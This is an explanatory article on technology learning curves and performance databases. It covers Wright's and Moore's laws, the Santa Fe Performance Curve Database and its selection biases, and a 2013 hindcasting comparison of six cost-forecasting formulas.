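# Technology performance databases and the extrapolation of learning curves as forecasting tools

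## What a technology improvement curve is

A technology improvement curve, or performance curve, plots a technology's cost or performance against time, production or another measure of effort. Engineers have drawn such curves since at least the 1930s, first for aircraft and later for computer chips, chemicals, solar panels and artificial intelligence. Some are surprisingly regular. Over decades, a product's cost may fall by about the same percentage every year, or every time the total number ever made doubles. Forecasters fit a simple formula to the data and extend it, assuming that progress will continue at roughly its past rate.

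Solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, are a good example. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the price of one watt of solar capacity at $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen to $0.82, a factor of about 2,330 in 57 years. That is an average decline of nearly 13% a year, though the average since 1980 has been closer to 10%. By contrast, the price of coal, after inflation, has varied by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive since the first commercial plants. Forecasters should therefore check that a technology's data show a steady decline before extrapolating it.

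The vertical axis usually shows unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, such as one transistor or one watt of solar capacity. The solar figures are strictly prices, which can change with a manufacturer's profit margin even if production costs don't. Adjusting for inflation matters most over long periods. A dollar in 1956 bought about seven and a half times as much as a dollar in 2013, so comparing the raw figures of $256 and $0.82 gives a 312-fold fall and misses most of the improvement. The choice of base year also changes the numbers on the axis. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources into one series for 1975 to 2024, in 2024 dollars, so its figures are higher than the same prices in 2013 dollars.

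### Logarithmic scales and straight lines

On a linear chart one metre tall, with zero at the bottom and $1,910 at the top, the 2013 price of solar modules would sit less than half a millimetre above the bottom, and all prices since 1980 would fit in the lowest centimetre or two. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so a drop from $100 to $50 takes up as much height as a drop from $1 to $0.50. On that scale, the fall from $1,910 to $0.82 is about eleven halvings of equal height.

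Researchers use two kinds of logarithmic chart, and each one turns a different formula into a straight line. On a semi-log chart, only the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows ordinary calendar years. Suppose cost falls by a constant percentage each year, a hypothesis known as the generalised Moore's law. Then cost *p* after *t* years is an exponential function of time, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the equation of a line:

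*p* = *p*₀ e^(*μt*), so log *p* = log *p*₀ + *μt*

Here *p*₀ is the starting cost and *μ* is the slope, which is negative when costs fall. For solar modules Farmer and Lafond estimate *μ* at about −0.10, and at that rate the price halves roughly every seven years.

On a log-log chart both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal one usually shows cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. The matching hypothesis is Wright's law: unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In symbols, with *x* for cumulative production, this is a power law:

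*p* = *a x*^(−*b*), so log *p* = log *a* − *b* log *x*

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−*b*), a number called the progress ratio. The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost per doubling, or 1 − 2^(−*b*). If the thousandth unit costs $100 and the learning rate is 20%, the two-thousandth costs $80, the four-thousandth $64 and the eight-thousandth about $51. Each further 20% cut takes twice as many additional units as the one before.

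The learning rate for solar modules can be estimated from two points on Our World in Data's chart *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*. In 1976, a watt cost $106.09 (in 2019 dollars) and the world had installed 0.3 megawatts. By 2019, the price was $0.38 and the total was 578,553 megawatts. The price fell 279-fold over nearly 21 doublings of cumulative capacity, which gives a learning rate of about 24%. A fit to all the points could give a somewhat different figure.

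The same technology can follow both laws at once. Farmer (2009) showed in *Patterns of technological evolution* that if production grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially, cost must be a power law of production. Between 1976 and 2019, cumulative solar capacity grew by about 40% a year on average and the price fell by about 12% a year. Steady rates like these produce a straight line on either chart, so nobody can tell from the line alone whether making more modules caused the price to fall. The two laws give different predictions when growth in production changes. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last, so Wright's law predicts that the yearly fall in cost will shrink towards zero, while the generalised Moore's law predicts no slowdown.

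### Extending the line and testing it

Extrapolation means continuing a fitted line beyond the last data point. The forecast horizon is how far ahead the forecast extends, usually in years. A 13-year forecast that starts at $0.82 in 2013 and falls 10% a year gives about $0.21 for 2026. The export price of a common type of Chinese module was $0.106 in November 2026, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). The comparison is rough because that figure comes from a different series and is in current dollars, but modules ended up at half the forecast price or less.

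Hindcasting tests a forecasting method without a 13-year wait. The researcher applies the method to data up to some past date and compares its forecasts with what followed. For example, *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2006–22*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), lists yearly US prices, not adjusted for inflation. The price fell from $3.50 in 2006 to $1.96 in 2010, or 13.5% a year. Extrapolating that rate gives a forecast of $0.95 for 2015, when the actual price was $0.71. Using only the data up to 2008, when the price was still $3.49, gives a forecast of about $3.47 for 2013. That is more than four times the actual price of $0.75. Because the results depend so much on the year in which the forecast starts, one hindcast is weak evidence for or against a method, and researchers repeat the exercise from every feasible year and for many technologies.

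### Wright, Moore and the Boston Consulting Group

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. The lines curved downwards on ordinary axes and looked straight on logarithmic ones, as Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*. Wright had little data, fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other. He attributed the savings to more proficient workers, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the work.

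Wright's claim was narrower than the law now named after him. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe it as a conjecture about one model of airplane built in one plant. A 1967 US Air Force thesis, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, records that it concerned the average labour cost of all the airplanes built so far. Hirschmann's *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964) says the commander of an American air base had reportedly noticed the pattern before Wright, in 1925. Researchers who later studied aircraft assembly settled on an "80% curve", in which the fourth plane took 80% as much labour as the second, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth.

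In 1965, a magazine asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratories at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of the electronic components industry. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, up to the point where too many chips came out defective. The design with the lowest cost per component had about 50 components at the time, and that number had been doubling roughly every year. Moore extended this trend for a decade and predicted 65,000 components by 1975. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, wrote that he had not expected much precision and mainly wanted to show that the technology had a future. The most complex chip on his updated chart for 1975 had about 32,000 components, which was several hundred times the 1965 number and about half of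 what he had predicted.

Moore (1975) then revised the forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* by splitting past growth into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better use of the space on the chip. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space, so he expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four and predicted that doubling would slow to every two years by the end of the decade.

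The slowdown began immediately. Moore had predicted it would come later because he knew that Intel, the company he had co-founded, was developing larger memory chips. These never reached the market as memories because stray particles from the packaging corrupted their data. He said he would have done better to trust his calculation and ignore what he knew about the chips. MIT News attributes the popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, to his 1965 article, but it appears in neither of his two papers.

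Both men wrote about particular products. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that Bruce Henderson founded in 1963, extended the idea to the full cost of almost anything. Henderson's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* dates the firm's "experience curve" to 1966, when its consultants compared semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated output. In some cases the inflation-adjusted price fell by about 25% with each doubling of that output. In others the price stayed flat in current dollars for long periods and then dropped steeply, so not all the original data fit a straight line. Henderson nevertheless claimed in a 1968 essay for BCG that all costs, including research, advertising and overheads, fell by 20–30% with each doubling, and that this decline continued without limit.

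Henderson added that the decline depended on competent managers, and later wrote that the absence of a decline was almost a sign of mismanagement. This makes the claim hard to test, since any exception can be blamed on bad management. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, accepts that the link between unit cost and cumulative output is among the best documented regularities in economics, but argues that direct evidence does not adequately support BCG's view that the link reflects organisational learning and has large consequences for strategy.

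### Three meanings of "learning curve"

In 1964, Hirschmann listed eight names for the same phenomenon, including "experience curve". Today "learning curve" has at least three meanings, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

The learning curve originally described a worker or a factory getting faster at a task. In Mishina's example, the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber, direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. A standard fit gives a fall of 27.9% per doubling of output, though Mishina warns that this estimate is biased. Hirschmann gives 20% as the usual figure for aircraft, and Henderson gives 10–15% for repetitive work generally, so no single rate applies to all factories. The improvement can also reverse. As Boeing wound down B-17 production in late 1944, labour per airframe rose to 21,357 hours, although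 cumulative production was still increasing.

In BCG's sense, the curve tracks the cost of a product across a whole industry. Falling labour hours are only one cause of the decline, alongside new designs, larger plants, cheaper materials and competition between firms. The solar curve is of this kind, since faster assembly work alone cannot explain a more than two-thousandfold fall in module prices.

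Machine-learning researchers use "learning curve" differently, for a plot of a model's error against the amount of data or computation used to train it. A researcher might train the same kind of model on a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand examples and measure the error each time. Neural scaling laws are formulas fitted to such results. These plots need not show falling costs. The researcher can also choose the values on the horizontal axis and repeat the experiment, which nobody can do with an industry's history.

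### What forecasters want from a curve

The line gives a central estimate, which Farmer and Lafond use to forecast the median, the cost that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. A planner also needs to know the spread around that number, because small differences in slope compound. Farmer's slides include a 2003 calculation of the investment needed before a newer energy technology breaks even with an established one such as coal: $30 billion at a learning rate of 25%, $60 billion at 20%, and $300 billion at 15%. Farmer and Lafond therefore argue for distributional forecasts, which give probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single value. Using data up to 2013, they forecast that the price of solar modules would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a roughly 5% probability that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

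Forecasters also want a warning when the curve no longer applies, which is the hardest thing to get because prices often move for reasons unrelated to the long-term trend. In January 2026, the benchmark price of Chinese solar modules rose 12.75% in one week after China moved to end an export tax rebate and cell costs increased, as pv magazine reported in *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). The rise was enough to undo a year of average progress. By November the price had fallen back below its January level, so a forecaster who concluded in January that the trend had ended would have been misled by a short-term fluctuation.

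A structural break is a lasting change in the rate or form of a trend, and in its first months it can look exactly like noise. Hirschmann advised factory managers to draw a band around the line wide enough to hold the usual scatter, and to look for a specific cause whenever a point fell outside it. In aircraft plants the cause was often a new model or a halt in production, after which labour hours jumped and then dropped quickly back towards the old slope. In 1975 Moore anticipated a break without waiting for stray points, because he knew which source of progress was about to run out. Farmer and Lafond do not try to predict breaks, but their records contain several, and they use the resulting forecast errors to widen the error bars on every forecast.

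## How a technology performance database is assembled

Farmer and Lafond could estimate the error bars on their solar forecast because they had cost records for dozens of other technologies. Most of those records came from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and colleagues built at the Santa Fe Institute. Nagy's team searched the literature for figures that other people had published, and chose technologies mainly by whether data were available.

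In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) describe the version of the database they used to compare forecasting formulas. They drew on research articles, government reports and market research, and applied a few minimal rules. A product had to keep the same functional unit throughout, such as a pound of a chemical. Its record had to cover at least ten years with no year missing and include production as well as cost or price, because testing Wright's law requires both. This produced 62 series, 10 to 39 years long, covering chemicals, hardware, energy and a few other products.

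### From published figures to a series

Farmer and Lafond built their DNA sequencing series, for example, from published figures for the cost of sequencing one human-sized genome. They used the September figure for 2001 and 2002 and the October figure for each later year. They then removed inflation using the US GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything the American economy produces. This gave them 13 yearly values in 2013 dollars, which fell by an average of 57% a year. Many other series consist of yearly averages. Averaging a randomly moving cost over each year makes successive yearly changes look more alike than they really were.

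Changing the base year multiplies every value by the same number, so it does not affect the slope of a curve. The database can therefore mix chemicals in 1966 dollars, transistors in 2005 dollars and Japanese beer in 1955 yen, as the list of units in Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies* shows. Uncorrected inflation, however, does change the slope. The list gives no base year for laser diodes (in yen) or Danish wind turbines (in kroner per kilowatt), so a user should check the original sources before relying on either.

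Some series measure a physical input per unit of output instead of a cost in money. The series for American cars is in gallons of fuel per mile, corn is in acres per thousand bushels, and milk is in cows per million pounds. These ratios fall as the technology improves, so researchers can treat them like costs, and they need no inflation adjustment. But they leave out most of what a farmer or driver pays for.

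Production figures raise a different problem, because records rarely go back to the first unit ever made. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fill in the missing years by assuming that production had always grown at its average rate in the record. If output in the first recorded year is *Q* and the growth rate is *g*, output in the earlier years was *Q*/(1 + *g*), *Q*/(1 + *g*)² and so on. These add up to an initial cumulative production of

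*Z* = *Q*/*g*

For a product whose output grows by 10% a year, the formula therefore puts production before the first year of data at ten times that year's output. For solar modules, whose output grew by about 37% a year, the figure is less than three times. US milk production grew by only 0.8% a year, so the formula adds about 125 times the first year's output, and cumulative production then rises by only about 70% over the 78 years of data. Fitting Wright's law to the series gives a learning rate of 83% per doubling of cumulative production, even though the number of cows needed per pound of milk fell by just 2% a year. Cumulative production never doubled during the record, so the 83% is an extrapolation. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may not be meaningful for every product, but apply it to all of them.

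### From 62 technologies to 66, 53 and 51

Farmer and Lafond needed only cost data for their tests, so they could use a wider range of records. Their series range from eight yearly values, for the sweetener sorbitol, to 79, for milk. They added a few datasets from other sources. Where they had two series for the same technology, they kept one, choosing by data quality and length, which left 66 series.

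Some technologies still appear twice. Low-density polyethylene, a common plastic, is listed under two names, and its cost falls by about 10% a year in one series and 8% in the other. The two series differ in length, which may explain part of the gap. Aluminium and magnesium also have two series each. Duplicates make a pooled dataset look like more independent evidence than it is, although here they also give a rough idea of the measurement error.

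Farmer and Lafond then dropped every technology that had not clearly improved. They applied a one-sided *t*-test to the yearly changes in log cost, and kept a series only if a technology with no underlying trend would show such a strong decline less than 10% of the time. Thirteen series failed, leaving 53. The result depends on how steady the decline is as well as how fast. Carbon black, a pigment and tyre filler, passed with a decline of about 1% a year because its cost hardly fluctuated, while Brazilian ethanol failed with a decline of about 5% a year. A 40-year series for magnesium passed, but a 19-year one failed.

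For their tests of Wright's law, Lafond and colleagues removed two more technologies. DNA sequencing had no production data, and production of electric ranges had not grown, so the formula for earlier output would divide by zero. Their dataset has 51 technologies.

### Where the data are now

The original database was a website, and Nagy gave its address in the abstract of a talk about the project. It is unclear whether the site still works, as web searches find none of its pages. The cost data are still available through Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), which has all 66 of Farmer and Lafond's series in a spreadsheet. Our World in Data also keeps dated archive copies of the page. The spreadsheet has one row per year from 1929 to 2013, but most of its cells are empty because the 66 series contain only about 1,250 yearly values, an average of 19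 each.

This copy has no production columns, so readers can use it to test the generalised Moore's law but not Wright's law. It does include the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped, so anyone can repeat their analysis with the failures put back.

### When the product changes

The requirement for a constant unit is the hardest inclusion rule to satisfy. The database records television costs in 1958 dollars per set, but sets at the end of the record were much better than those at the beginning. Nagy and colleagues give transistors as another example, since one transistor in a modern chip may perform very differently from an early one sold separately. In both cases the unit cost understates progress. Making coal and nuclear plants cleaner and safer also cost money, and a series in dollars per unit of electricity or capacity includes the expense but not the benefit.

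Economists correct for such changes with hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a product contributes to its price. The researcher collects prices and specifications for many models over several years and fits an equation such as

log *price* = *a* + *b* log(*screen size*) + *c* (*remote control*) + *d*ₜ

Here *b* and *c* measure how much more buyers pay for a larger screen or a remote control. The term *d*ₜ has a separate value for each year *t* and shows how the price of a set with fixed features has changed. Suppose the average set cost $200 in both 1950 and 1955, adjusted for inflation, while the typical screen grew from 12 to 20 inches. If *b* is 0.8, a 20-inch set would have cost about $300 in 1950. The quality-adjusted price fell by a third, although the average price did not change. The method misses any improvement left out of the equation, such as better reliability.

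Farmer and Lafond did not adjust their data for quality. The economist Robert Gordon had published adjustments for some durable goods in 1990, but extending them to every series would have taken too much work, and dropping all the doubtful series would have left little to study. They argue that cleaner data would very likely improve the forecasts, so their results are a lower bound on the accuracy that is possible. This argument is reasonable if the errors are random noise, but less convincing if quality improved steadily, because the error then changes the slope and the method forecasts a price per unit that few buyers care about.

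### Prices instead of costs, and a book from 1972

Researchers would prefer production costs, but companies rarely publish them, so some of the series contain prices instead. Lafond and colleagues point out that this creates a bias whenever prices and costs change at different rates. A company may sell a new product at a loss to win customers and raise its margin later, or its margin may shrink as competitors arrive. If a manufacturer's markup falls from 50% of cost to 10% over ten years, the price drops by about 3% a year with no technical progress. That error would be serious for Danish wind turbines, whose recorded decline is about 4% a year, but small for transistors, at nearly 40%.

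The database is also weighted heavily towards one industry and period. Farmer and Lafond class 43 of the 66 series as chemicals, a group that includes plastics and metals. Many of these stop at around 1970 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Forecasts made from them were therefore not tested against the oil crisis of 1973, which made the raw material for most plastics far more expensive. The 43 series also provide fewer than 43 independent tests, because the chemicals shared the same post-war boom and many of the same inputs.

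### The missing failures

A technology enters the database only if people made it for years and somebody published its costs. Lafond and colleagues note that most of the records come from published studies of experience curves, not from a representative sample of products, and that they know of no database with comparable unit costs for everything. Researchers who study experience curves have more reason to write about products that follow one. Products that companies abandoned after three years, or never managed to sell, are absent. In the full set of 66 technologies, only crude oil and US nuclear power became more expensive on average.

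Filtering for improvement removes more series. The clearest case is nuclear power, where the cost of each watt of new capacity rose by about 14% a year on average over 20 yearly values. Six of the ten energy series failed the test, compared with four of the 43 chemicals, so the filter matters most for the industry in which people most often use these forecasts. Its main effect is to hide how much costs can rise. It changes the typical rate of progress only slightly. Farmer and Lafond estimate a median cost decline of about 7% a year for the 53 technologies they kept and about 6% for all 66.

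The filter also depends on hindsight, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it had improved, and then tested forecasts made from points within that record. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which technologies would pass. To check whether their results depended on the choice of data, Farmer and Lafond removed half of the 53 technologies at random and repeated the analysis 10,000 times. The pattern of forecast errors hardly changed, so no small group of technologies was responsible for it. But random removal cannot show how the errors would change if the sample included technologies that nobody recorded.

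The database is therefore evidence only that costs tend to keep falling for products that have stayed in production, left a record and improved over that record as a whole, not that technology in general gets cheaper at a predictable rate. This evidence is useful for forecasting the cost of solar modules, which had fallen steadily for decades. It is much less useful for a new technology with three years of data, whose costs might follow a path like that of solar or nuclear. Farmer and Trancik, in *Dynamics of technological development in the energy sector*, found that wind and solar had followed much more regular trends than nuclear fission or natural gas, partly because gas depends more on a scarce resource. A forecaster can use such differences to judge which past technologies a new one resembles, but the database alone is not enough to decide this.

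Adding more technologies to a database will not remove selection bias if all of them are ones that caught on. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) assembles records of how 120 technologies spread, but all of them are mature, so it leaves out those that never caught on.

### Measuring a function instead of a product

Koh and Magee organised their data by function in two papers, one on information technology (2006) and one on energy (2008), both cited in Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress*. They measured how well technology stores, transports or transforms information or energy. The Santa Fe database, by contrast, has separate series for hard disks, in dollars per megabyte, and memory chips, in dollars per thousand bits. A functional series could cover both, along with the magnetic tape that came before them, as long as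 each measurement used the same unit, such as bits stored per dollar.

Measuring a function such as data storage across technologies avoids some of the trouble with changing products, since a megabyte is the same on a tape or a disk. It also lets a trend continue when one technology replaces another. But the resulting series can't forecast the cost of disks in particular, and Wright's law is hard to apply to it because there is no obvious way to add up the cumulative production of tapes, disks and chips. Selection also remains a problem, because a series that follows the best available device at each date leaves out the less successful ones.

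### Two technologies in detail

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, collected about 20,000 data points on just two technologies, solar power and onshore wind. The introduction gives the number of countries covered as 65 for solar and 68 for wind, while the methods section gives 102 and 111. Richer countries are over-represented. Only 1,671 of the data points are for the levelised cost of electricity (LCOE), the average cost of generating a unit of electricity over a plant's lifetime. The others include the components of that cost and the amount of capacity and electricity in each country.

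The components fit together in a formula:

LCOE = (*I* × *C* + *O*) / *Y*

The cost of electricity per kilowatt-hour is (*I* × *C* + *O*) / *Y*, where *I* is the cost of building one kilowatt of capacity, *C* is the share of that cost that investors must recover each year, *O* is yearly maintenance and *Y* is the electricity that a kilowatt generates in a year. If a solar plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt, investors recover 8% a year, maintenance costs $10 and each kilowatt generates 1,200 kilowatt-hours, the electricity costs 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Recording each component separately shows trends that are hidden in the total. For example, wind turbines have become cheaper, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not.

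Baumgärtner and Farmer gathered the LCOE figures by hand from journal articles and from reports by companies and public bodies. Where they lacked a cost, they sometimes used a price, such as the rate in a contract to buy a wind farm's power. Figures from different sources often differed because they were based on different assumptions, so the two researchers adjusted them to a common set. The largest source, the International Renewable Energy Agency, had used simplified financing costs for the years before 2021, and they replaced these with estimates for each country. For wind, they also replaced developers' predictions of output with figures based on the electricity turbines had generated.

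Other missing values had to be estimated. Few sources report the cost of everything in a solar or wind farm apart from the panels or turbines, so this was calculated by subtracting the panel or turbine price from the total. Wind developers usually order turbines one to two years before a farm opens, so the calculation for wind used the turbine price from 18 months earlier. When a country had defaulted on its debt and its bond yields were missing, the yields were estimated from previous years and neighbouring countries. The Santa Fe database instead excluded any series with a missing year.

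As a check, Baumgärtner and Farmer compared the LCOE figures with values calculated from their components, and found that the components explained about 99% of the variance. Some of this agreement comes from how they prepared the data. They had already adjusted the LCOE figures to match their own assumptions about financing and maintenance, and had worked out the solar output figures partly from the LCOE data.

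The dataset also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Costs in different countries tend to fall together, because countries buy similar equipment and learn from one another. Baumgärtner and Farmer had solar installation costs for 42 countries, but estimate that these carry about as much information as five independent series, or about 15 after subtracting the global average. They could test their forecasts of how countries differ from that average, but had only two short series for the global trends, too few for a meaningful test. For those trends they relied on earlier tests of the same methods on more than 50 technologies, which mostly used data from the Performance Curve Database.

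## The competing formulas and how they were tested

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues used their 62 series to compare six formulas for forecasting unit cost, including the generalised Moore's law and Wright's law. The other four measure production differently or combine two explanations in one equation.

### Six formulas

All six formulas predict the logarithm of unit cost, log *p*, from one or two of three quantities: the year *t*, the number of units *q* made that year, and cumulative production *x*, which includes that year's units. Therefore *x* − *q* is total production through the end of the previous year.

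| Formula | Equation | Cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moore (generalised) | log *p* = *c* + *μt* | time |
| Wright | log *p* = *c* − *b* log *x* | cumulative production |
| Wright, lagged one year | log *p* = *c* − *b* log(*x* − *q*) | cumulative production up to last year |
| Goddard | log *p* = *c* − *s* log *q* | annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | log *p* = *c* − *s* log *q* − *b* log(*x* − *q*) | annual production and past cumulative production |
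| Nordhaus | log *p* = *c* + *μt* − *b* log *x* | time and cumulative production |

The constant *c* sets the starting level. Researchers estimate it separately for each technology, along with the slopes *μ*, *b* and *s*.

Moore's law predicts cost from time alone, so its forecast stays the same if a government doubles its orders. Wright's law uses cumulative production as a measure of all the effort that has gone into a product, and assumes that manufacturers never lose what they have learned. The lagged version leaves out the current year's units to allow for a delay before experience lowers costs.

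Goddard proposed the third explanation in a 1982 article, *Debunking the learning curve*. It attributes the savings purely to economies of scale, meaning that a factory makes each unit more cheaply when it makes more units per year. Goddard's formula therefore predicts that the unit cost will return to its old level if annual output does, whereas under Wright's law the savings are permanent.

The last two formulas each include two sources of progress, and the contribution of each is estimated from the data. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, studied 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company. The formula named after them has separate terms for scale and experience. The Nordhaus formula, from a 2009 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, separates the effect of experience from progress that would have happened without it.

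### Fitting the formulas

Nagy and colleagues fitted every formula by ordinary least squares. This method chooses the constants that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the recorded and fitted values of log *p*. For a formula with one variable, the slope of the best line is

slope = Σ(*X* − *X̄*)(*Y* − *Ȳ*) / Σ(*X* − *X̄*)²

where *Y* is log *p*, *X* is the variable on the horizontal axis (log *x* for Wright's law, *t* for Moore's) and the bars mark averages over the record. A formula with two variables has three constants to choose instead of two, but the researcher minimises the same sum.

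Suppose a product costs $100 when cumulative production reaches 1,000 units, $80 at 2,000, $60 at 4,000 and $58 at 8,000. A least-squares line fitted to these points on logarithmic scales has a slope of −0.28, so cost falls 17.5% with each doubling of production, and the line gives a forecast of $45 at 16,000 units. But at 8,000 units the line gives $54, which is below the recorded cost of $58. A forecaster who applies the same learning rate to the recorded $58 gets $48 at 16,000 units.

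Nagy and colleagues forecast by extending the fitted line, the traditional practice. In their forecast for solar electricity, based on data up to 2009, the cost drops sharply in the first year because recent prices had risen above the trend. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model starts from the last recorded cost instead.

Taking logarithms before fitting gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. The earliest and most expensive years would dominate a fit to raw dollars. A 10% error in the 1956 price of solar modules is $191 a watt, more than 200 times the 2013 price.

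### Sahal's identity

Sahal explained in 1979 why a technology with steady exponential trends in cost and production follows both Wright's and Moore's laws. The derivation takes three lines. Let cost fall at rate *m* and cumulative production grow at rate *g*:

*p* = *B* e^(−*mt*) and *x* = *A* e^(*gt*)

Solve the second equation for time:

*t* = (log *x* − log *A*) / *g*

Then put this into the logarithm of the first:

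log *p* = log *B* − *mt* = [log *B* + (*m*/*g*) log *A*] − (*m*/*g*) log *x*

The part in square brackets is a constant, so this is Wright's law with *b* = *m*/*g*. Goddard's formula fits equally well under these conditions. If annual production has grown at a constant rate for a long time, cumulative production stays in fixed proportion to it, so replacing one with the other changes only the constant.

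If a technology's cost falls by about 9.5% a year (0.10 in natural log) while its cumulative production rises by about 35% a year (0.30 in natural log), the exponent in Wright's law is −0.10/0.30 = −0.33. Each doubling of cumulative production then multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.33), or about 0.79, so the learning rate is about 21%. If both trends continue for ten years, Moore's law predicts that the cost will fall to e^(−1), or 37%, of its starting value. Cumulative production grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, over the same period, so Wright's law also gives 37%.

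To see how well real technologies fit this pattern, Nagy and colleagues estimated *m*, *g* and the Wright exponent separately for each series. The exponent was close to *m*/*g* in nearly every case. Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison using a different fitting method. For solar modules, log cost fell by 0.121 a year and log cumulative production grew by 0.318, a ratio of 0.381, and the directly fitted exponent was 0.380. For transistors, the ratio was 0.856 and the fitted exponent was 0.849. The match was poorer for Danish wind turbines, whose production had grown erratically. The ratio implies a learning rate of about 7%, and the direct fit implies about 5%.

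A close match shows that production grew steadily, but it doesn't help a forecaster determine which law is correct. Cumulative production is also steadier than annual production because one bad year hardly changes a running total. For primary aluminium, the yearly change in log output had a standard deviation of 0.256, compared with 0.040 for the yearly change in log cumulative output. Cumulative production can therefore grow at a nearly steady rate over time even in an industry with large booms and slumps.

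### When production growth changes

If growth in log cumulative production suddenly slows from 0.30 to 0.10 a year, the cost after ten years under Moore's law is still 37% of its starting level. Under Wright's law, log cost falls by only 0.33 × 0.10 = 0.033 a year, so the cost after ten years is 72% of its starting level. Two forecasters with the same data and equally good fits would therefore differ by a factor of nearly two. If growth had instead doubled to 0.60, the figure would be about 14% under Wright's law and still 37% under Moore's law.

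Goddard's formula would leave the cost almost unchanged. For cumulative growth to slow this abruptly, annual output must first fall by about 60%, and it then takes ten years to recover. If the slowdown is gentler, so that annual output never falls but its log grows by only 0.10 a year, the cost ends at 56% of its starting level under Wright's law and 72% under Goddard's. A forecaster therefore has to specify whether cumulative or annual production is slowing.

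The choice of formula already affects forecasts for solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at their current rate, they would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Extending the past exponential decline in cost gives a median of about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for solar electricity in 2050, while Wright's law, with plausible scenarios for slower deployment, gives 1.2 to 1.5 cents. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast. Baumgärtner and Farmer call these the two best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average global costs, but say it is still unclear which is better once growth slows.

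### The 2013 contest

Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. In each of the 62 series, they started from every feasible year and forecast the cost for every later year in the record. If fitting a line requires at least five years of data, a ten-year record yields 15 forecasts and a 39-year record yields 595.

The score for each forecast was the logarithmic error:

error = log(*actual cost*) − log(*forecast cost*)

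The logarithms are base ten, so an error of 0.5 in either direction means the forecast was wrong by a factor of about three. With this score, a forecast of twice the actual cost is as bad as a forecast of half, and errors for beer can be compared with errors for transistors.

Averaging these errors would have been misleading for several reasons. Forecasts made in 1970 and 1971 for the same year share nearly all their data, so they tend to be wrong together. Errors also grow with the forecast horizon, and long records supply most of the long-range forecasts. Nagy and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of the errors themselves. After trying various transformations, they found that the square root of the absolute error grew roughly in a straight line with the horizon *h*, in years:

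√|error| = (*α*_formula + *α*_technology) + (*β*_formula + *β*_technology) × *h* + noise

This is a mixed-effects model. Each formula has its own fixed intercept and slope, shared by all technologies. The technology terms are random effects, meaning the model treats the 62 technologies as draws from one population and estimates how widely that population varies. The noise term allows for more scatter when errors are larger, and for similarity between forecasts made from or for neighbouring years. The model has 16 parameters, whereas fitting a separate line for every technology under each of five formulas would have taken 620. Nagy and colleagues fitted it to 37,745 errors.

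The five formulas that remained after Nordhaus's was eliminated performed almost equally well. Their intercepts all lay between 0.16 and 0.19, and their slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. The root error grew by about 0.025 a year, which Nagy and colleagues describe as 2.5% a year, although the figure is not a percentage of the cost. Squaring the root error and converting it back gives a typical miss of about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of three after 20.

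Wright's law was narrowly the best. Moore's law had slightly larger errors at long horizons, and the difference in slope was of borderline statistical significance. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula also did worse at long horizons, and its slope was significantly steeper than those of Goddard's formula and both the lagged and unlagged versions of Wright's law. Goddard's formula had significantly larger errors than all the others at short horizons. One likely reason is that annual output fluctuates. In a recession, Goddard's formula predicts a rise in cost as soon as output falls, while cumulative production is barely affected.

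Nagy and colleagues concluded that cumulative production contains some information that annual production lacks, which suggests that experience matters as well as scale. But they noted that Goddard's formula was not much worse than the others, and that their database contained few products whose annual production had fallen substantially. Such products would test the formulas much better, because cumulative production keeps rising while annual production declines.

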